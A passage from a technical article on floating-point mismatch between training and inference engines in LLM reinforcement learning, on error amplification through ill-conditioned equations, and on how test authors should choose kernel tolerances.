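Training software often monitors the mismatch. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes a framework that logs the average log difference and the variance of the probability ratio at every step. Such averages can fail to show the start of a collapse. In one of the vLLM runs, the average divergence stayed close to VeXact's for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

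A few tokens can account for most of the difference between two engines. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a token could have a probability above 0.4 in one engine and 0.01 in the other, while the rest of the answer differed by about 0.001. Its developers therefore limited each token's difference instead of the average. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially sensitive. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny change can send a token to different subnetworks, which changes its output by far more than a rounding error.

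### Whether precision is to blame

Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause, but experiments with VeXact suggest that differences between the kernels matter more directly. VeXact stabilized training by making the two engines' arithmetic identical, without a finer format. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes during training and that smaller updates can suppress it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter model, found that the mismatch grew without limit when the developers removed a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One correction, IcePop, only delayed the collapse until about step 2,700.

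BF16 doesn't always cause a collapse either. In *Relax*, the reward became positive after about 15 steps in FP16 and about 30 in BF16, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. These findings are compatible if differences between kernels create the mismatch, coarser formats enlarge it, and the training settings affect whether it keeps growing.

None of these experiments used kernels from a speed-rewarded optimizer, but they show that kernels in different engines need to agree closely with each other, which the usual closeness test doesn't check. Two kernels can each be within the tolerance of a reference and still differ from each other by up to twice that tolerance. Replacing a kernel in only one engine could therefore make training less stable, even if the new kernel is more accurate than the old one.

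### Calculations that amplify errors

A language model chooses among tokens, so a small error changes its text only when two candidates are nearly tied. Scientific programs often need the numbers themselves, and some calculations magnify errors enormously. Consider two equations:

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1 and y = 1. Suppose a kernel computes the right-hand sides and returns 2 instead of 2.0001 for the second. This error of 0.0001 passes KernelBench's current FP32 tolerances, which allow 0.0003 here, but it changes the solution to x = 2 and y = 0.

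The condition number measures how much a problem can magnify relative errors, and for these equations it is about 40,000. An error of one FP32 unit roundoff can grow to about 0.24%, which may be acceptable. An error of one TF32 or FP16 unit roundoff can leave no correct digits in the answer. PyTorch warns that its own equation solvers may silently return wrong results when a matrix is close to having no inverse. Switching to double precision often helps, but not always.

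Scientific computing doesn't always need high precision, though. Schkufza and colleagues' faster simulation and the programs for HPL-MxP both work with less, but only because their designers know what happens to the low-precision results afterwards.

### What a test author needs to know about use

Before choosing a tolerance, a test author needs to know how large and how small the values get in real use, including intermediate values. If any of these values can fall outside FP16's range, an FP16 kernel is unsafe even if its error on ordinary inputs is small.

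The author also needs to know what the next step does with the output. If it ranks the results, small errors matter only in near-ties. If it subtracts two nearly equal results or solves equations with them, the allowance must shrink by roughly the factor by which that step magnifies errors. For the two equations above, the relative error in the right-hand sides must be no more than about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the solution within 1%.

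The acceptable error per call also shrinks when a kernel is used repeatedly. Suppose a network calls a kernel in each of 64 layers, later layers pass errors on unchanged, and the user can accept a total error of 1%. If the errors are independent, each call can contribute up to about 0.125%. If the errors all have the same sign, as they can when hardware rounds toward zero, the limit is about 0.016%.

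If another program has to reproduce the kernel's results, as in reinforcement learning, the author should compare the two implementations directly, because measuring how far each one is from a reference doesn't show whether they agree with each other.

The author needs to know how many bad results the user can accept, and whether anyone would notice them. A NaN often stops a program or shows up in a log, while a forecast that is wrong by 2% looks like any other forecast. A limit on average error may be enough for a chatbot, but a program that controls a machine may need a limit on the worst-case error.
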